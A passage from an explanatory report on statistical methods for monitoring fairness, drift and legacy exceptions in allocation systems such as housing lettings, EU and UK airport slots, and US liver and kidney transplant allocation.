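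where $\varepsilon$ is random noise and $\rho$, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the score follows the risk. Risk has a bell-shaped distribution in two groups, A and B, and group A's average is higher by $\Delta$. Everyone whose score exceeds a cutoff $t$ receives the good, so the cutoff rises as supply falls. For high cutoffs, the ratio of the two groups' chances grows roughly as

$$D = \frac{P(Y_A > t)}{P(Y_B > t)} \propto e^{t\rho\Delta}$$

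Most people in both groups are above a low cutoff. As the cutoff rises toward the extreme end of each distribution, the share of people who qualify shrinks much faster in group B than in group A.

The researchers then tried this on two sets of real records. The first covered 583 families served by a Toronto child welfare agency. The researchers used a language model to classify 37,201 case notes by whether they recorded progress towards the family's goals. A family's risk score was the share of its notes that recorded no progress. Families served by the agency's inner-city teams had an average score of 0.443, compared with 0.385 for families served by other teams. The second set covered 135,482 American breast cancer patients. The researchers trained a model to predict death from the disease within five years, and the average score was 0.418 for Black patients and 0.325 for white patients.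 The table gives each group's chance of selection, with the ratio in brackets.

| Share of people served | Toronto families, inner and outer city | Breast cancer patients, Black and white | Simulated groups A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 97.0% and 93.9% (1.03) | 96.8% and 94.8% (1.02) | 97.4% and 92.6% (1.05) |
| 45% | 49.7% and 42.9% (1.16) | 58.7% and 43.1% (1.36) | 54.8% and 35.2% (1.56) |
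| 25% | 32.6% and 21.5% (1.52) | 37.3% and 23.3% (1.60) | 32.9% and 17.1% (1.92) |
| 5% | 9.1% and 3.2% (2.84) | 8.8% and 4.5% (1.96) | 7.4% and 2.6% (2.85) |

The researchers used real records, but they built both scores themselves and calculated who would have been selected. The figures therefore show what a ranking would do under scarcity, not what either the health system or the agency did. A higher ratio isn't necessarily unfair, since the group that gains has the higher measured risk.

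The trend also depends on the measure. In Toronto the difference between the groups' chances was 11.1 percentage points when 25 percent of families were served and 5.9 points when 5 percent were. Comparing refusals instead of successes reverses the trend in the ratio. With 95 percent served, outer-city families were twice as likely as inner-city ones to be turned away (6.1 against 3.0 percent), but with 5 percent served they were only about 6 percent more likely. Moon and colleagues defend the ratio of successes because it reflects what people experience when they try to get help. That is reasonable when very few succeed, but a monitor should publish each group's chances so that readers can calculate any of these measures.

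Strict priority for one category can have a similar effect without any score. Moon and Guha took counts from a large North American city's shelters in October 2024 and assumed that families would get permanent housing before single adults. Refugee claimants were more likely than others to be in families. If there were housing for 468 people (about 5 percent of the shelter population), 5.5 percent of refugees and 4.4 percent of non-refugees would receive it, a relative gap that they put at 26 percent. Giving families 70 percent of the housing and single adults 30 percent would reduce the gap to 13 percent. This too is a stylised calculation, and the researchers chose the weights arbitrarily.

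The ratio between two groups' chances becomes very sensitive when one group's chance is close to zero. If one group has a 41 percent chance and another has 2 percent, a cut that takes one percentage point from each roughly doubles the ratio, from 20.5 to 40. Before blaming staff for a change like this, a monitor should rerun the same rules on the same applicants with last year's supply. The part of the change that disappears is due to scarcity. Moon and colleagues recommend doing a version of this in advance by reporting the ratio at a range of supply and accuracy levels. Accuracy matters because a more precise score also raises the ratio in their model, so retraining can affect access much as a budget cut does.

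### Why monthly checks fail

Suppose the housing office has averaged two emergency bypasses a month, in line with its 2 percent expectation, and the number rises to five a month. If bypasses occur independently at a steady average rate, a month at the old rate has a 5.3 percent chance of five or more. A monthly test at the 5 percent level would therefore never detect the change. But three such months total 15 bypasses instead of the expected six, and the chance of 15 or more at the old rate is about 0.1 percent.

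False alarms also add up over the months, just as they do when a monitor tests many groups at once. If nothing has changed, the chance of at least one in a year of monthly tests at the 5 percent level is

$$1 - 0.95^{12} \approx 0.46$$

A monitor could limit the yearly risk of a false alarm to 5 percent by testing at about the 0.4 percent level each month. But that makes a real rise harder to detect, and the limit holds for only 12 checks. The monitor needs a method that combines evidence across months.

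### The cumulative sum test

The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, keeps a running total of how far the count exceeds an allowance:

$$S(t) = \max\left(0,\; S(t-1) + x(t) - k\right)$$

Here $x(t)$ is the number of bypasses in month $t$ and $k$ is the allowance. The total starts at zero and cannot fall below it, so a long period with few bypasses doesn't build up credit against later ones. The monitor raises an alarm when the total passes a limit $h$.

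The allowance lies between the normal rate and the rate that the monitor wants to catch. For counts like these, the standard choice is

$$k = \frac{5 - 2}{\ln(5/2)} \approx 3.27$$

In a month with two bypasses, the total falls by 1.27, but not below zero. In a month with five, it rises by 1.73. If $h$ is 5 and the office records five bypasses every month, the total goes from zero to 1.73, then 3.46, then 5.19, which triggers the alarm in month three. Five bypasses a month would never cross the traditional limit of three standard deviations above the mean, which is $2 + 3\sqrt{2}$, or 6.24.

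A lower $h$ gives earlier alarms but more false ones. The last column below assumes the true rate is still two a month.

| Limit $h$ | Alarm with five bypasses every month | Average wait for a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Month 1 | 16 months |
| 3 | Month 2 | About 8 years |
| 5 | Month 3 | About 46 years |
| 7 | Month 5 | About 290 years |

Raising $h$ by one makes false alarms about two and a half times rarer and delays a true alarm by a little over half a month. A limit of 5 looks like a good trade-off for a single office, but a monitor who used it for 50 offices would still have to investigate roughly one false alarm a year.

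Real counts will vary from month to month, which makes CUSUM and the monthly limit closer in speed than the example suggests. If the count averages five, about one month in four will have seven or more, so the monthly limit detects the rise after 4.2 months on average, while CUSUM takes just under four. CUSUM's greater advantage here is that it gives a false alarm about every 46 years, compared with every 18 for the monthly limit. An alarm from either method is a reason to review the files, but it doesn't show that the extra bypasses were improper, since a winter with several house fires could produce five genuine emergencies a month.

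The same test works for a gap between groups. At each check, Narla's version takes the difference between two groups' success rates, adds any excess over 0.11 to a running total, and raises an alert when the total passes 0.1. A steady difference of 0.15 would trigger an alert at the third check. Amazon sells a tool that recalculates bias measures on live data at set intervals, but, as Narla notes, it evaluates each interval separately, so small excesses can persist without triggering it.

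### Betting against the allocation

Even with a limit of 7, CUSUM will eventually raise a false alarm if it runs long enough. Some monitors may want a stronger guarantee, for instance because an alarm leads to a public accusation. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) offers a test that keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen figure, however often the monitor checks the data and whenever it stops.

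The monitor imagines a gambler who starts with a stake of 1 and bets that the system treats two groups differently. Take the housing lottery in which wheelchair users should have the same chance as everyone else. At each step the monitor draws one applicant from each group and records $y_0$ and $y_1$, which are 1 for an applicant who got a flat and 0 for one who didn't. It then multiplies the stake by

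$$1 + \lambda (y_0 - y_1)$$

The gambler must choose $\lambda$, the direction and size of the bet, before seeing the results. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, the stake grows by half if only the first applicant got a flat, halves if only the second did, and otherwise doesn't change.

If the lottery is fair, the gambler's average gain on each bet is zero. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the stake ever reaches $1/\alpha$ times its starting value is then at most $\alpha$. For a 5 percent error rate, the alarm goes off when the stake reaches 20 times its starting value. With the bet above, eight results in a row in the gambler's favour would be enough. The limit holds over the whole life of the system, so a monitor can check every day without raising the chance of a false alarm above 5 percent.

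A gap half as large takes about four times as long to find, or slightly more, because the expected number of observations rises roughly with $1/\Delta^2$, where $\Delta$ is the difference between the groups' chances. A monitor can also permit a small gap, as Meta's settlement did. In that version, the gambler splits the stake equally between two bets, one for each direction of the gap, and the alarm goes off when either bet reaches 40 times its starting amount, which is 20 times the whole stake.

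Applying the method to bypasses shows how it relates to CUSUM. Each month the monitor multiplies the stake by the probability of that month's count if the true rate is five, divided by its probability if the rate is two. A month with five bypasses multiplies the stake by 4.86, so two in a row raise a stake of 1 to 23.6, past the alarm level of 20. CUSUM with a limit of 5 would take one month longer. But a month with two bypasses multiplies the stake by 0.31. After a year of such months, less than a millionth of the stake would be left, and it would take 11 months of five bypasses to reach 20. CUSUM would still take three, because its total cannot fall below zero.

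Chugg's team reduces this problem by adjusting the size of each bet to past results. The first bet is zero, and the stake tends to stay near 1 while the groups do equally well. The researchers prove that, up to a constant factor, a gap that opens late takes as many further observations to find as one that existed from the start. Their guarantee also holds when changes affect both groups equally, such as a fall in the number of flats. It does not ensure an alarm if a gap opens for a while and then closes.

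Chugg and colleagues compared the betting method with conventional tests on stored data about credit defaults, census respondents and health insurance. Repeating the conventional tests without correction produced far too many false alarms. Halving the permitted error at every new test mostly solved this but made the tests slower than betting. In one experiment, the researchers replaced a fair model with an unfair one after 400 steps, and even the corrected tests sometimes exceeded their permitted rate of false alarms.

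### What a monitor can establish from a stream of decisions

No test can find every kind of drift. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, examine the limits by treating decisions as tosses of coins whose bias may change. A monitor can always calculate the share of heads so far, but it can't determine the long-run share without assumptions about how the coins change. If a coin has come up tails every time, it may do so forever, or somebody may replace it after the millionth toss with one that always comes up heads. A monitor can't tell which will happen from the earlier tosses. If the bias never changes, a monitor can estimate it with increasing precision.

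The same team distinguishes two kinds of guarantee for a monitor's estimates. Under a pointwise guarantee of 95 percent, the stated range has a 95 percent chance of being right at any one moment, but over an endless run it will almost certainly be wrong at some point. Under a uniform guarantee, there is a 95 percent chance that the range is right at every moment, including all future ones, which requires wider ranges. Monthly tests at the 5 percent level give only a pointwise guarantee, which is why at least one goes wrong in 46 percent of years.

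In *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (2025), Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues built monitors of both types for systems whose inner workings are unknown. They assume the system is a Markov chain, meaning that the probability of the next event depends only on the current state. In their lending example, an applicant from one of two groups arrives with a credit score from 1 to 4, and the bank grants or refuses a loan. If the monitor has access to the group, score and decision, it needs few further assumptions to estimate how differently the bank treats the two groups.

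If a monitor sees the group and the decision but not the credit score, the events it sees may depend on hidden ones. The researchers argue that the monitor then cannot tell from a single record whether the bank is fair unless three further conditions hold. The system must have run long enough to settle into a stable pattern, it must not move through its states in a fixed cycle, and the monitor must know a limit on how long the effects of the starting state last. The last condition is hard to verify from outside. An operator could make it unnecessary by disclosing the scores, which is a good argument for giving monitors full records.

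Both kinds of monitor are built on the assumption that the chain's probabilities stay constant, so they measure persistent unfairness better than drift. If the housing office had two bypasses a month for five years and then five a month for half a year, the average over the whole period would be 2.27 a month, which is correct but which few people would take as a warning. Henzinger and colleagues mention separate work in which the population may change in response to decisions, but that work offers only the pointwise guarantee.

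### Inputs that change and outcomes that nobody sees

Because outcomes take time to arrive, many monitors look for changes in the inputs instead, such as applicants' ages or incomes. But *MLDEMON* (Ginart, Zhang and Zou, 2022) points out that input drift is neither necessary nor sufficient for a loss of accuracy. The housing model's inputs could look the same as last year even though shelter nights had stopped tracking need. Or a hundred new applicants might be much younger than the rest, and the model might still rank them well. With many input variables, a monitor may also have too few cases to detect a harmful change.

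Ginart's team therefore had experts check some cases continuously, and more when the inputs looked unusual. They tested this on eight streams of data, including an old email inbox and Australian weather records. In another, they gradually added photographs of people in masks to imitate the start of a pandemic, and two were wholly artificial. Their method generally balanced errors against checking costs better than one that requested checks only after an input alarm, which can fail badly when the alarm misses the change. Ginart and colleagues also note that no checking schedule can guarantee its performance unless there is a limit on how fast conditions can change. The lesson for the housing office is to verify a few random files every month, even when nothing looks wrong.

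Some outcomes are never observed. A bank learns whether its borrowers repay, but not whether the people it refused would have repaid. Similarly, a transplant hospital can't observe how long the patients it passed over would have survived with the kidney. A score may therefore wrongly reject a growing number of good candidates while the outcomes of the people it selects continue to look excellent.

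The nausea calculator has the opposite problem. It predicts the risk of nausea without preventive treatment, so a monitor can check its predictions only on untreated patients, and doctors tend to treat those with high scores. Feng's team shows that a monitor can still use the untreated patients if it compares people with the same predicted risk and one of two conditions holds. Either doctors' treatment decisions are unrelated to any differences in risk that remain after accounting for the score and other recorded facts, or the bias those decisions introduce stays constant.

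To illustrate the second condition, suppose that 30 percent of patients with a predicted risk of 30 percent would fall ill without treatment. Doctors identify and treat the frailest, so only 24 percent of the untreated patients fall ill. If that figure later rises to 34 percent and doctors still select patients in the same way, the level is still misleading but the ten-point rise is real. The condition fails if doctors come to trust the calculator more and pay less attention to frailty. In simulations, Feng and colleagues also found that too much trust can delay detection, because when doctors treat nearly everyone with a high score, few untreated patients remain for testing the high predictions.

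### Decisions that change later data

An allocation system helps to create the data that people later use to judge it. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days. Suppose it flags 100 patients, of whom 40 would return if the hospital did nothing. The hospital arranges early appointments for all 100 and prevents half of the returns. Only 20 patients come back, so the model appears half as accurate in its warnings as it really was. A monitor that ignored the effect of the appointments would count the 20 prevented returns as the model's errors and raise an alarm.

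Feedback can also make a model look better than it is. Emergency doctors who see that a model rated a patient as high risk may be more willing to readmit that patient, which makes the prediction come true. In a housing office, the waiting list changes because people whom the formula ranks low stay on it while others leave. They make up a growing share of the applicants, so the success rate falls without any change in the formula.

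The researchers compared six monitoring procedures in simulations, using three definitions of adequate performance and data from two sources. One was ordinary records, and the other was patients whom the hospital randomly assigned to follow-up or no follow-up, which removes the influence of the model's advice on treatment. Random assignment would be hard to defend for a donor liver. But where applicants have nearly equal claims, a lottery among them would give a monitor the same kind of evidence with little downside. Moon, Tamura and Guha suggest lotteries within bands of similar scores because lotteries reduce the effect of scarcity on relative access.

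### Evidence from live systems

The evidence for these tests comes from simulations and stored records, and the researchers did not report running any of them on an allocation system while it was making decisions. The nausea study comes closest, because the records, the calculator's decline and the pandemic were all real, although the researchers studied them afterwards. *Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2025) replays past records from COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Journalists had found after the fact that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than white ones. The replay suggests that a monitor could have detected this disparity early, while courts were still using the scores.

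Narla created the drift artificially, moving the gap between groups 60 percent of the way back to its uncorrected size over a series of simulated observations, so the test had a smooth and lasting change to find. A real change might be irregular, or staff might reverse it when they learn that someone is monitoring the allocations. These studies provide good evidence that the methods work when their assumptions hold, but less evidence about how often the assumptions hold in a housing office or whether anyone acts on the alarm.

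### The choice of baseline

Every test for drift compares the present with some earlier period, and the choice of period can decide the result. Suppose bypasses at the housing office average two a month in the first year, three in the second, four in the third and five in the fourth. One monitor keeps the first year as its baseline, while another replaces its baseline every January with the year just ended, to keep it current. Both use CUSUM with a limit of 5 and look for a rise of three bypasses a month above their baseline.

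| Year | Bypasses a month | Allowance with the first-year baseline | Result | Allowance with a yearly baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3.27 | No alarm | 3.27 | No alarm |
| 3 | 4 | 3.27 | Alarm in month 7 | 4.33 | No alarm |
| 4 | 5 | 3.27 | Above the allowance every month | 5.36 | No alarm |

The yearly baseline never triggers an alarm, because each increase becomes part of the baseline before the next one occurs. By the end of the fourth year, staff have bypassed people 72 more times than they would have at the original rate. An operator could quietly loosen the rules through gradual increases like these without falsifying any records.

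A monitor can still use recent figures to catch sudden changes, provided it also keeps a fixed baseline and publishes both comparisons. It should count bypasses per 100 lettings so that growth in the housing stock doesn't look like drift. If the council looks at the evidence and decides that five emergencies per 100 lettings are acceptable, the monitor can make that the new baseline and record who decided it and when.

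However, a fixed baseline detects only change. If one of the two monthly bypasses in the first year was already a favour under an expired agreement, the monitor treats that favour as normal, and neither baseline will reveal it.

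## Legacy exceptions and how a monitor finds them

A legacy exception is one that has outlived the rule, agreement or circumstance it was made for, such as a favour that staff still grant under an expired agreement. To find such exceptions, a monitor has to ask who permitted each departure from the rules and whether the reason for it still exists.

### How legacy exceptions differ from violations and errors

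Suppose the council in the housing example once agreed with a local hospital to give flats, ahead of the waiting list, to patients who were well enough to leave but had no home. The hospital has since closed, but clinics that took on its patients still send referral letters, and clerks still act on them.

While the hospital was open, these lettings were current exceptions. They are now legacy exceptions, and whether they are also violations depends on the wording of the agreement. If the agreement ended when the hospital closed, the lettings violate the priority order. If it had no end date, they may be lawful, and the council has to decide whether it still wants them. Errors are simpler because nobody ever permitted them. If a clerk mistypes an applicant's registration date, the office should correct the record and has no policy to debate.

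Legacy exceptions take at least five forms.

| Form | Example in a housing office | Where a monitor would look |
|---|---|---|
| Written entitlement kept from an old regime | Families from an estate demolished decades ago still have first choice of flats | Past and present versions of the rules |
| Waiver past its expiry date | Staff still apply a one-year waiver of the income limit | Dated permissions, compared with later lettings |
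| Special case in code | The program adds 50 points for a district that no longer exists | Residuals against a separately written program |
| Override under a catch-all reason | Clerks enter "other" for a whole class of applicants | Case notes behind the reason codes |
| Unwritten custom | Clerks hold ground-floor flats for retired caretakers | Unexplained residuals, then interviews |

### The residual method

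A monitor can find most legacy exceptions by recomputing the allocation from the written rules and explaining the differences. If the housing office lets 1,200 flats in a year and the recomputed result matches 1,128 of those lettings, the monitor has 72 differences to explain.

Next, the monitor subtracts the exceptions that somebody now authorises. Of the 72 residuals, 24 are emergencies on the published list, which matches the expected 2 percent of all lettings. After the monitor confirms each emergency from its file, 48 lettings, or 4 percent of the total, remain unexplained.

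The monitor then groups those 48 by reason code, officer, site and age (how far back similar cases go). In this example, the groups are as follows.

| Lettings | Reason code | Officers | Site | Earliest similar case | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | "Other" | Seven | Northern branch | 14 years ago | Agreement with the closed hospital |
| 12 | "Other" | One | All branches | 16 months ago | The officer's own overrides |
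| 6 | None | Five | All branches | No pattern | Data errors |

No single grouping would have been enough. Grouping by reason code puts 42 lettings together and mixes the hospital's patients with the officer's choices. Grouping by officer spreads the hospital cases across seven people, about four each, which looks like ordinary variation.

Finally, the monitor opens the earliest file in each group to find out who approved the departure and on what authority. This step also exposes clusters that are due to chance. Here, the first referral letter cites the hospital agreement. The monitor finds no permission for the 12 overrides, so it treats them as possible violations, but it should hear from the officer first, in case a predecessor taught them the practice as a custom. The office corrects the six data errors, and the monitor reruns the year's data.

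The hospital agreement accounts for more flats than all the emergencies combined. Because the rate was a steady 2.5 flats a month, it would not have triggered any of the drift tests.

### Conformance checking

Conformance checking is a related method from process mining, the analysis of event records from business software. It requires an event log and a model of the intended process, as *A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking* (2025) explains. For each case, the log contains a trace, the sequence of steps that staff recorded. The output shows where each trace departs from the model, and how closely the trace and the whole log conform to it.

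The simplest techniques test each trace against separate rules, such as "verify income before making an offer". Replay techniques run a trace through the model event by event. Alignment techniques, the state of the art according to *Computational Complexity of Alignments* (2026), match the recorded steps with the required ones as closely as possible. *Declarative Guideline Conformance Checking of Clinical Treatments* (2022) calls a recorded step with no place in the model a log move, and a required step with no record a model move.

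Suppose the housing office requires six steps: register, verify, rank, offer, accept and sign. A hospital patient's trace has five: register, verify, referral letter, accept and sign. The best alignment contains one log move (the letter) and two model moves (rank and offer). If each move costs 1, the total cost is 3. A common measure of fitness compares this with the cost of matching nothing, which here is 5 + 6:

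$$1 - \frac{3}{5 + 6} \approx 0.73$$

If the same three moves recur in 30 traces, the monitor has found the hospital group without relying on reason codes. *Partial Order Resolution of Event Logs for Process Conformance Checking* (2020) describes steps as hotspots of non-conformance when they often show up as deviations across a log.

Standard conformance checking covers only the order of the steps. If a clerk completes all six in order but offers the flat to the applicant at rank 300, the trace still gets a perfect fitness of 1, whereas recomputation would catch the letting. Recomputation misses skipped steps that don't change the result. If staff bypassed the ranking for a hospital patient who would have come top anyway, the recomputed letting matches the real one, and only the trace shows the missing step. A monitor with access to both kinds of record should use both methods. It also shouldn't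 assume that every deviation is bad, since some are good practices that the designers of the process had not thought of.

### Exceptions inside the rules

An exception in the written rules produces no discrepancy when the monitor recomputes the allocation, because the monitor applies the exception too. Suppose the housing rules give 50 extra points to the households of former shipyard workers, and the shipyard closed in 1988. Every letting that depends on those points will be among the 1,128 that match the monitor's results.

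A monitor can find legacy exceptions by comparing successive versions of the rules. For each clause, the monitor records when it first appeared, what reason its drafters gave, and whether the people, places and bodies it mentions still exist. A clause that has stayed the same through five rewrites may be sound, or nobody may have reviewed it.

The monitor can also find out who gains from each clause by deleting it and rerunning the year's allocations. If 40 flats go to different people without the shipyard points, the 40 households that lose their flats are the beneficiaries. The monitor should also delete related clauses together, because one can hide the effect of another. If a second clause favours residents of the streets around the shipyard, deleting either one alone may change very little.

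A monitor cannot prove that a clause is a legacy exception just by listing who benefits from it. Deleting the reserve for wheelchair users would also take flats from an identifiable group, but the reason for that reserve still exists.

### Airport slots in the European Union

Airport slots are a large real-world example of an entitlement inside the rules. A slot is permission to land or take off at a busy airport at a particular time, and airlines normally hold slots in series, such as every Tuesday at 9 a.m. for a season. Under Article 10 of the EU's 1993 Slot Regulation, an airline must use at least 80 percent of its slots in one summer or winter to keep precedence for the same series in the next equivalent season. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2020) calls these entitlements "grandfather" or "historic" rights.

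If an airline uses at least 24 of the slots in a series of 30 weekly slots, the airport's slot coordinator must give it the series again, even if a rival would fly larger planes or serve a city with no other connection. Recomputing the allocation would show no residual. At an airport where every airline met the threshold, historic rights would decide the allocation of all existing slots, and newcomers would compete only for new capacity.

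Recomputation can still catch an airline that keeps a series without having earned it, if the monitor uses the right season's threshold. The EU relaxed the rule during the pandemic, when passenger demand fell by as much as 89 percent, according to the European Commission. As demand returned, member states agreed on a threshold of 75 percent for one winter, up from 64 percent, as reported in Air Freight News' *EU nations opt for compromise on airline slot rules this winter*. An airline that used 23 of 30 slots, or 77 percent, would have kept its series that winter but would lose it under the normal 80 percent rule. If a coordinator's software still applied the expired 75 percent threshold today, the airline would keep the series, and a monitor applying 80 percent would find the error.

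Monitors also need shared definitions, because two of them could otherwise recompute the same season and reach different answers. ACNL, the Dutch slot coordinator, adopted a written policy on what counts as a series and how to determine whether an airline has used it, in force from the winter 2025 season. The policy follows guidance that several European coordinators wrote to harmonise their decisions.

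Historic rights benefit airlines that already hold slots, since only those airlines can have them. The airports' association ACI EUROPE has complained that the rules follow "principles set by incumbent airlines for incumbent airlines", according to Business Traveller (2023). The regional airlines' association, ERA (2025), is more moderate. It accepts the original purpose of continuity but notes that some groups hold a concentrated share of slots at congested airports, and it asks for more transparency about how airlines hold and transfer slots.

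ERA's distinction is useful because airlines still need continuity. They sell tickets and schedule aircraft months ahead, and a route that could vanish every season would be hard to run. The precedence as a whole is therefore hard to dismiss as outdated. A monitor can more usefully ask how much of the protection goes beyond continuity. Answering that requires public records of who has held each series and for how long.

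### Slot relief in Britain

Britain kept the slot rules after leaving the EU. During a fuel crisis linked to conflict in the Middle East, its government let airlines return some slots for summer 2026 without losing their historic rights. One aim, according to an explanatory document on the UK Parliament website, was to prevent "ghost flights", which airlines fly empty or nearly empty only to keep their slots. ACI EUROPE (2026) objected that nobody had demonstrated a fuel shortage, and that the government had disregarded the coordinators' recommendation on using existing provisions for justified non-use.

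According to ACL's *Utilisation of the UK Governments alleviation related to fuel Situation (NS26)* (2026), airlines held 970,278 slots at nine airports. The government let them return about 5 percent in each of two rounds. They returned 5,276 slots in the first round and 2,288 in the second, or 0.54 and 0.24 percent of their holdings. The combined returns were under 8 percent of what the relief allowed.

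The low take-up is consistent with ACI EUROPE's view that airlines did not need the relief, but many may have cancelled flights without using the extra allowance because they could already leave a fifth of each series unused. Take-up also varied by airport and airline. Heathrow accounted for 71 percent of the slots returned in the first round, while airlines at Luton and Leeds Bradford returned none. At Manchester, Etihad returned all 46 slots it was allowed to in that round. These airlines were using a current exception and had done nothing wrong, but a monitor can group its use by airport and airline to see whom to ask if the relief outlasts the crisis.

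### Exception points for liver transplants

Liver allocation in the United States tests the method on exceptions that people grant case by case. These exceptions exist because the calculated severity score does not capture the urgency of some conditions, including some liver cancers. Eleven regional boards decided hospitals' requests for higher scores until May 2019, when one national board took over. *National Liver Review Board Two Year Post-Acuity Implementation Report* (Foutz, 2022) compares two-year periods before and after the change.

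| Measure | May 2017 to May 2019 | February 2020 to February 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| First requests approved | 88.2% | 80.9% |
| First requests filed as "other specify" | 39.9% | 21.2% |
| Renewals approved | 95.0% | 96.1% |
| Renewals approved automatically | 26.4% | 69.3% |
| Scores assigned because time ran out | 323 | 8 |
| Liver-only transplants with an exception score | 32.8% | 19.1% |

The second row shows how a catch-all reason can hide a known group. Under the regional boards, hospitals had to file many liver cancer requests as "other specify" if the patient did not meet the standard criteria or wanted to skip a six-month delay for administrative reasons. The later system let them choose the correct diagnosis. Bile duct cancer also became a separate choice, and hospitals filed 198 first requests under it in two years, compared with none before. Part of the fall in "other specify"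 requests therefore came from better labels, not from fewer requests for unusual exceptions.

The catch-all's share of first requests has since grown, from 21.4 percent in the two years ending in June 2022 to 23.9 percent in the next two (Schumacher, 2025, *Median MELD at Transplant Around the Donor Hospital Two-Year Monitoring Report*). The increase could reflect unusual patients or a new group that needs its own label. To find out, a monitor would have to read the 2,417 forms or a sample of them.

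Before the national board, patients with exceptions for conditions other than liver cancer received between 11.3 and 22.7 percent of liver-only transplants, depending on the region. Afterwards they received between 4.1 and 8.3 percent. The gap between the highest and lowest regions narrowed from 11.4 percentage points to 4.2, but the highest region's share was still about twice the lowest's.

These changes can't all be attributed to the national board. The pandemic overlapped with about 23 of the 24 months in the second period. A new policy that distributed livers by distance from the donor hospital took effect on the day that period began, and exception scores had also stopped rising on a fixed schedule. The near disappearance of scores that nobody decided on is easier to attribute to the new review process, because such scores depend on how boards handle requests and have little to do with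 the supply of livers.

Hospitals also filed new first requests after denials, and these succeeded 67.1 percent of the time in the earlier period and 56.4 percent in the later one. UPMC (2026), a hospital group in Pittsburgh, reported on 4,179 liver cancer requests for 3,124 patients that the national board reviewed between July 2022 and July 2024. A monitor who counted requests without linking them by patient would overstate how many people the board had turned away.

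### Whether a legacy exception should go

After a monitor finds a legacy exception, someone still has to decide what to do about it. The housing office's hospital agreement treats people unequally, because a homeless patient whose clinic knows about the old letters gets a flat while an equally ill patient elsewhere waits. The agreement also weakens accountability, because voters can't object to a priority that clerks apply out of habit as they could if it were in the council's published rules.

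However, people may have relied on the exception. A clinic may have discharged someone last week because it expected a flat to be ready. The exception may also correct a fault in the rule. If the points formula ignores people who are stuck in hospital, abolishing the agreement would leave them with no way to get a home. The liver exceptions correct a fault of this kind, and without them some cancer patients would be ranked by a score that misses much of the danger they are in.

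The council can protect most of those who relied on the letters by treating past and future lettings differently. Existing tenants keep their flats, and patients get flats if a clinic has already discharged them in reliance on a letter. The council then decides in public whether homeless patients should have priority. If so, the rule ought to cover every hospital, and if not, clerks stop accepting the letters on a stated date. The monitor can supply the count and the history, but it has no mandate to choose between these outcomes.

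Airlines have a stronger reliance argument because much of a slot's value lies in future seasons, and they may have bought aircraft expecting to keep their slots. This supports a long notice period more than permanent protection. Newcomers also have interests. When the EU relaxed its slot rules during the pandemic, the Council of the EU wanted airlines that used spare capacity to have some chance of keeping those slots.

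Another solution, used in organ allocation, is to convert old exceptions when the rule changes. In June 2022 the transplant network began to calculate liver exception scores from typical scores around the donor's hospital instead of the patient's. Schumacher notes that patients already waiting had their exception scores converted to the new terms. Some may have lost priority they were counting on, but if they had stayed on the old terms, patients with the same illness would have competed under different rules.

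### Expiry dates

An exception without an expiry date continues until somebody notices it and ends it. Adding an expiry date makes it lapse unless somebody asks for more time, and any such request creates a record of who asked and why. If the hospital agreement had expired every two years, it would have lapsed at the first renewal date after the hospital closed, because the hospital could no longer sign for an extension.

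Critics object that renewal becomes routine, and the liver allocation figures appear to support them. Hospitals must renew exception scores every 90 days, and 95 to 96 percent of renewals succeed. Software approved about 84 percent of renewals automatically in the two years to June 2024, a figure calculated from Schumacher's counts.

Those rates are less damning than they look, because patients approved automatically must still meet written criteria, which a monitor can recheck. Among the renewals that went to a board, denials rose from 2.3 to 6.1 percent between Foutz's two periods. The boards may have become stricter, or automatic approval may have removed the easy cases. Either way, the overall approval rate does not show the rise in denials among requests that needed judgement.

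Slots provide some evidence that expiry dates work. The EU suspended its threshold after the Iraq war and the SARS outbreak, in the 2009 recession, and again in the pandemic, but by 2026 the normal requirement was back to 80 percent. Historic precedence, which has no general end date, has lasted for over 30 years. However, airlines may come to expect relief in the next crisis if it is granted repeatedly, so the grounds for each waiver matter as much as its length. Travel Extra's *Europe’s airports welcome Commission guidance on airport slot rules* reports that in 2026 the Commission endorsed case-by-case relief for cancellations caused directly by fuel shortages but excluded higher fuel prices as grounds. A coordinator can ask for evidence of a shortage, whereas Britain's flat 5 percent allowance produced a count of returned slots without establishing whether each airline needed the relief.

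Expiry dates create work and can hurt people who miss a deadline. American hospitals filed 12,686 renewals of liver transplant exceptions in the two years to February 2022, and a patient could lose priority if a form was late. Reminders and automatic checks reduce that risk for straightforward cases. For the rest, nobody should approve a renewal they benefit from, and a reviewer should assess a random sample as if they were new requests. If an exception has passed several such reviews, the rule-making body should consider adding it to the general rule.

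## Patients passed over: exceptions in United States organ allocation

Procurement staff in the United States can give an organ to someone out of the order of the match run when they fear that it will otherwise go to waste. This exception has no expiry date and no cap, and staff went from using it rarely to using it routinely within about five years. About 1 in 45 transplanted organs were allocated out of sequence in 2018, and nearly 1 in 5 were by 2024 (He, Thomas and Reed, 2026, *Impact of the 2024 Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network Kidney Donor Profile*). Staff entered millions of bypasses in the network's computer system over this period, so the case is a good test of how much monitors can achieve when records exist.

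### How an organ leaves the match run

Most out-of-sequence organs are allocated through an open offer, in which the procurement organisation picks a hospital and lets it give the organ to any of its patients. This skips patients higher on the list, and staff enter a code to explain why. OPTN's *Allocation Out of Sequence (AOOS)* lists five codes that identify such an allocation. Code 861 stands for operational reasons at the procurement organisation, 862 for the donor's medical urgency, and 863 and 887 for expedited placement, which means looking for a hospital that will take the organ quickly. Code 799 stands for "other, specify", and staff type in a reason.

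That last code hides a lot. Yu, Husain and colleagues (2026), in *Expedited Transplant Allocation Using a Paired Kidney Cohort*, counted about 14 million bypassed kidney offers under codes 861 to 863 between 2020 and 2024. They then searched the typed reasons under "other" for phrases such as "open offer" and "aggressive", and found another 1.06 million. A monitor that counted only the specific codes would have missed 7 percent of the total. (The numbers are so large because one kidney can pass over thousands of people.)

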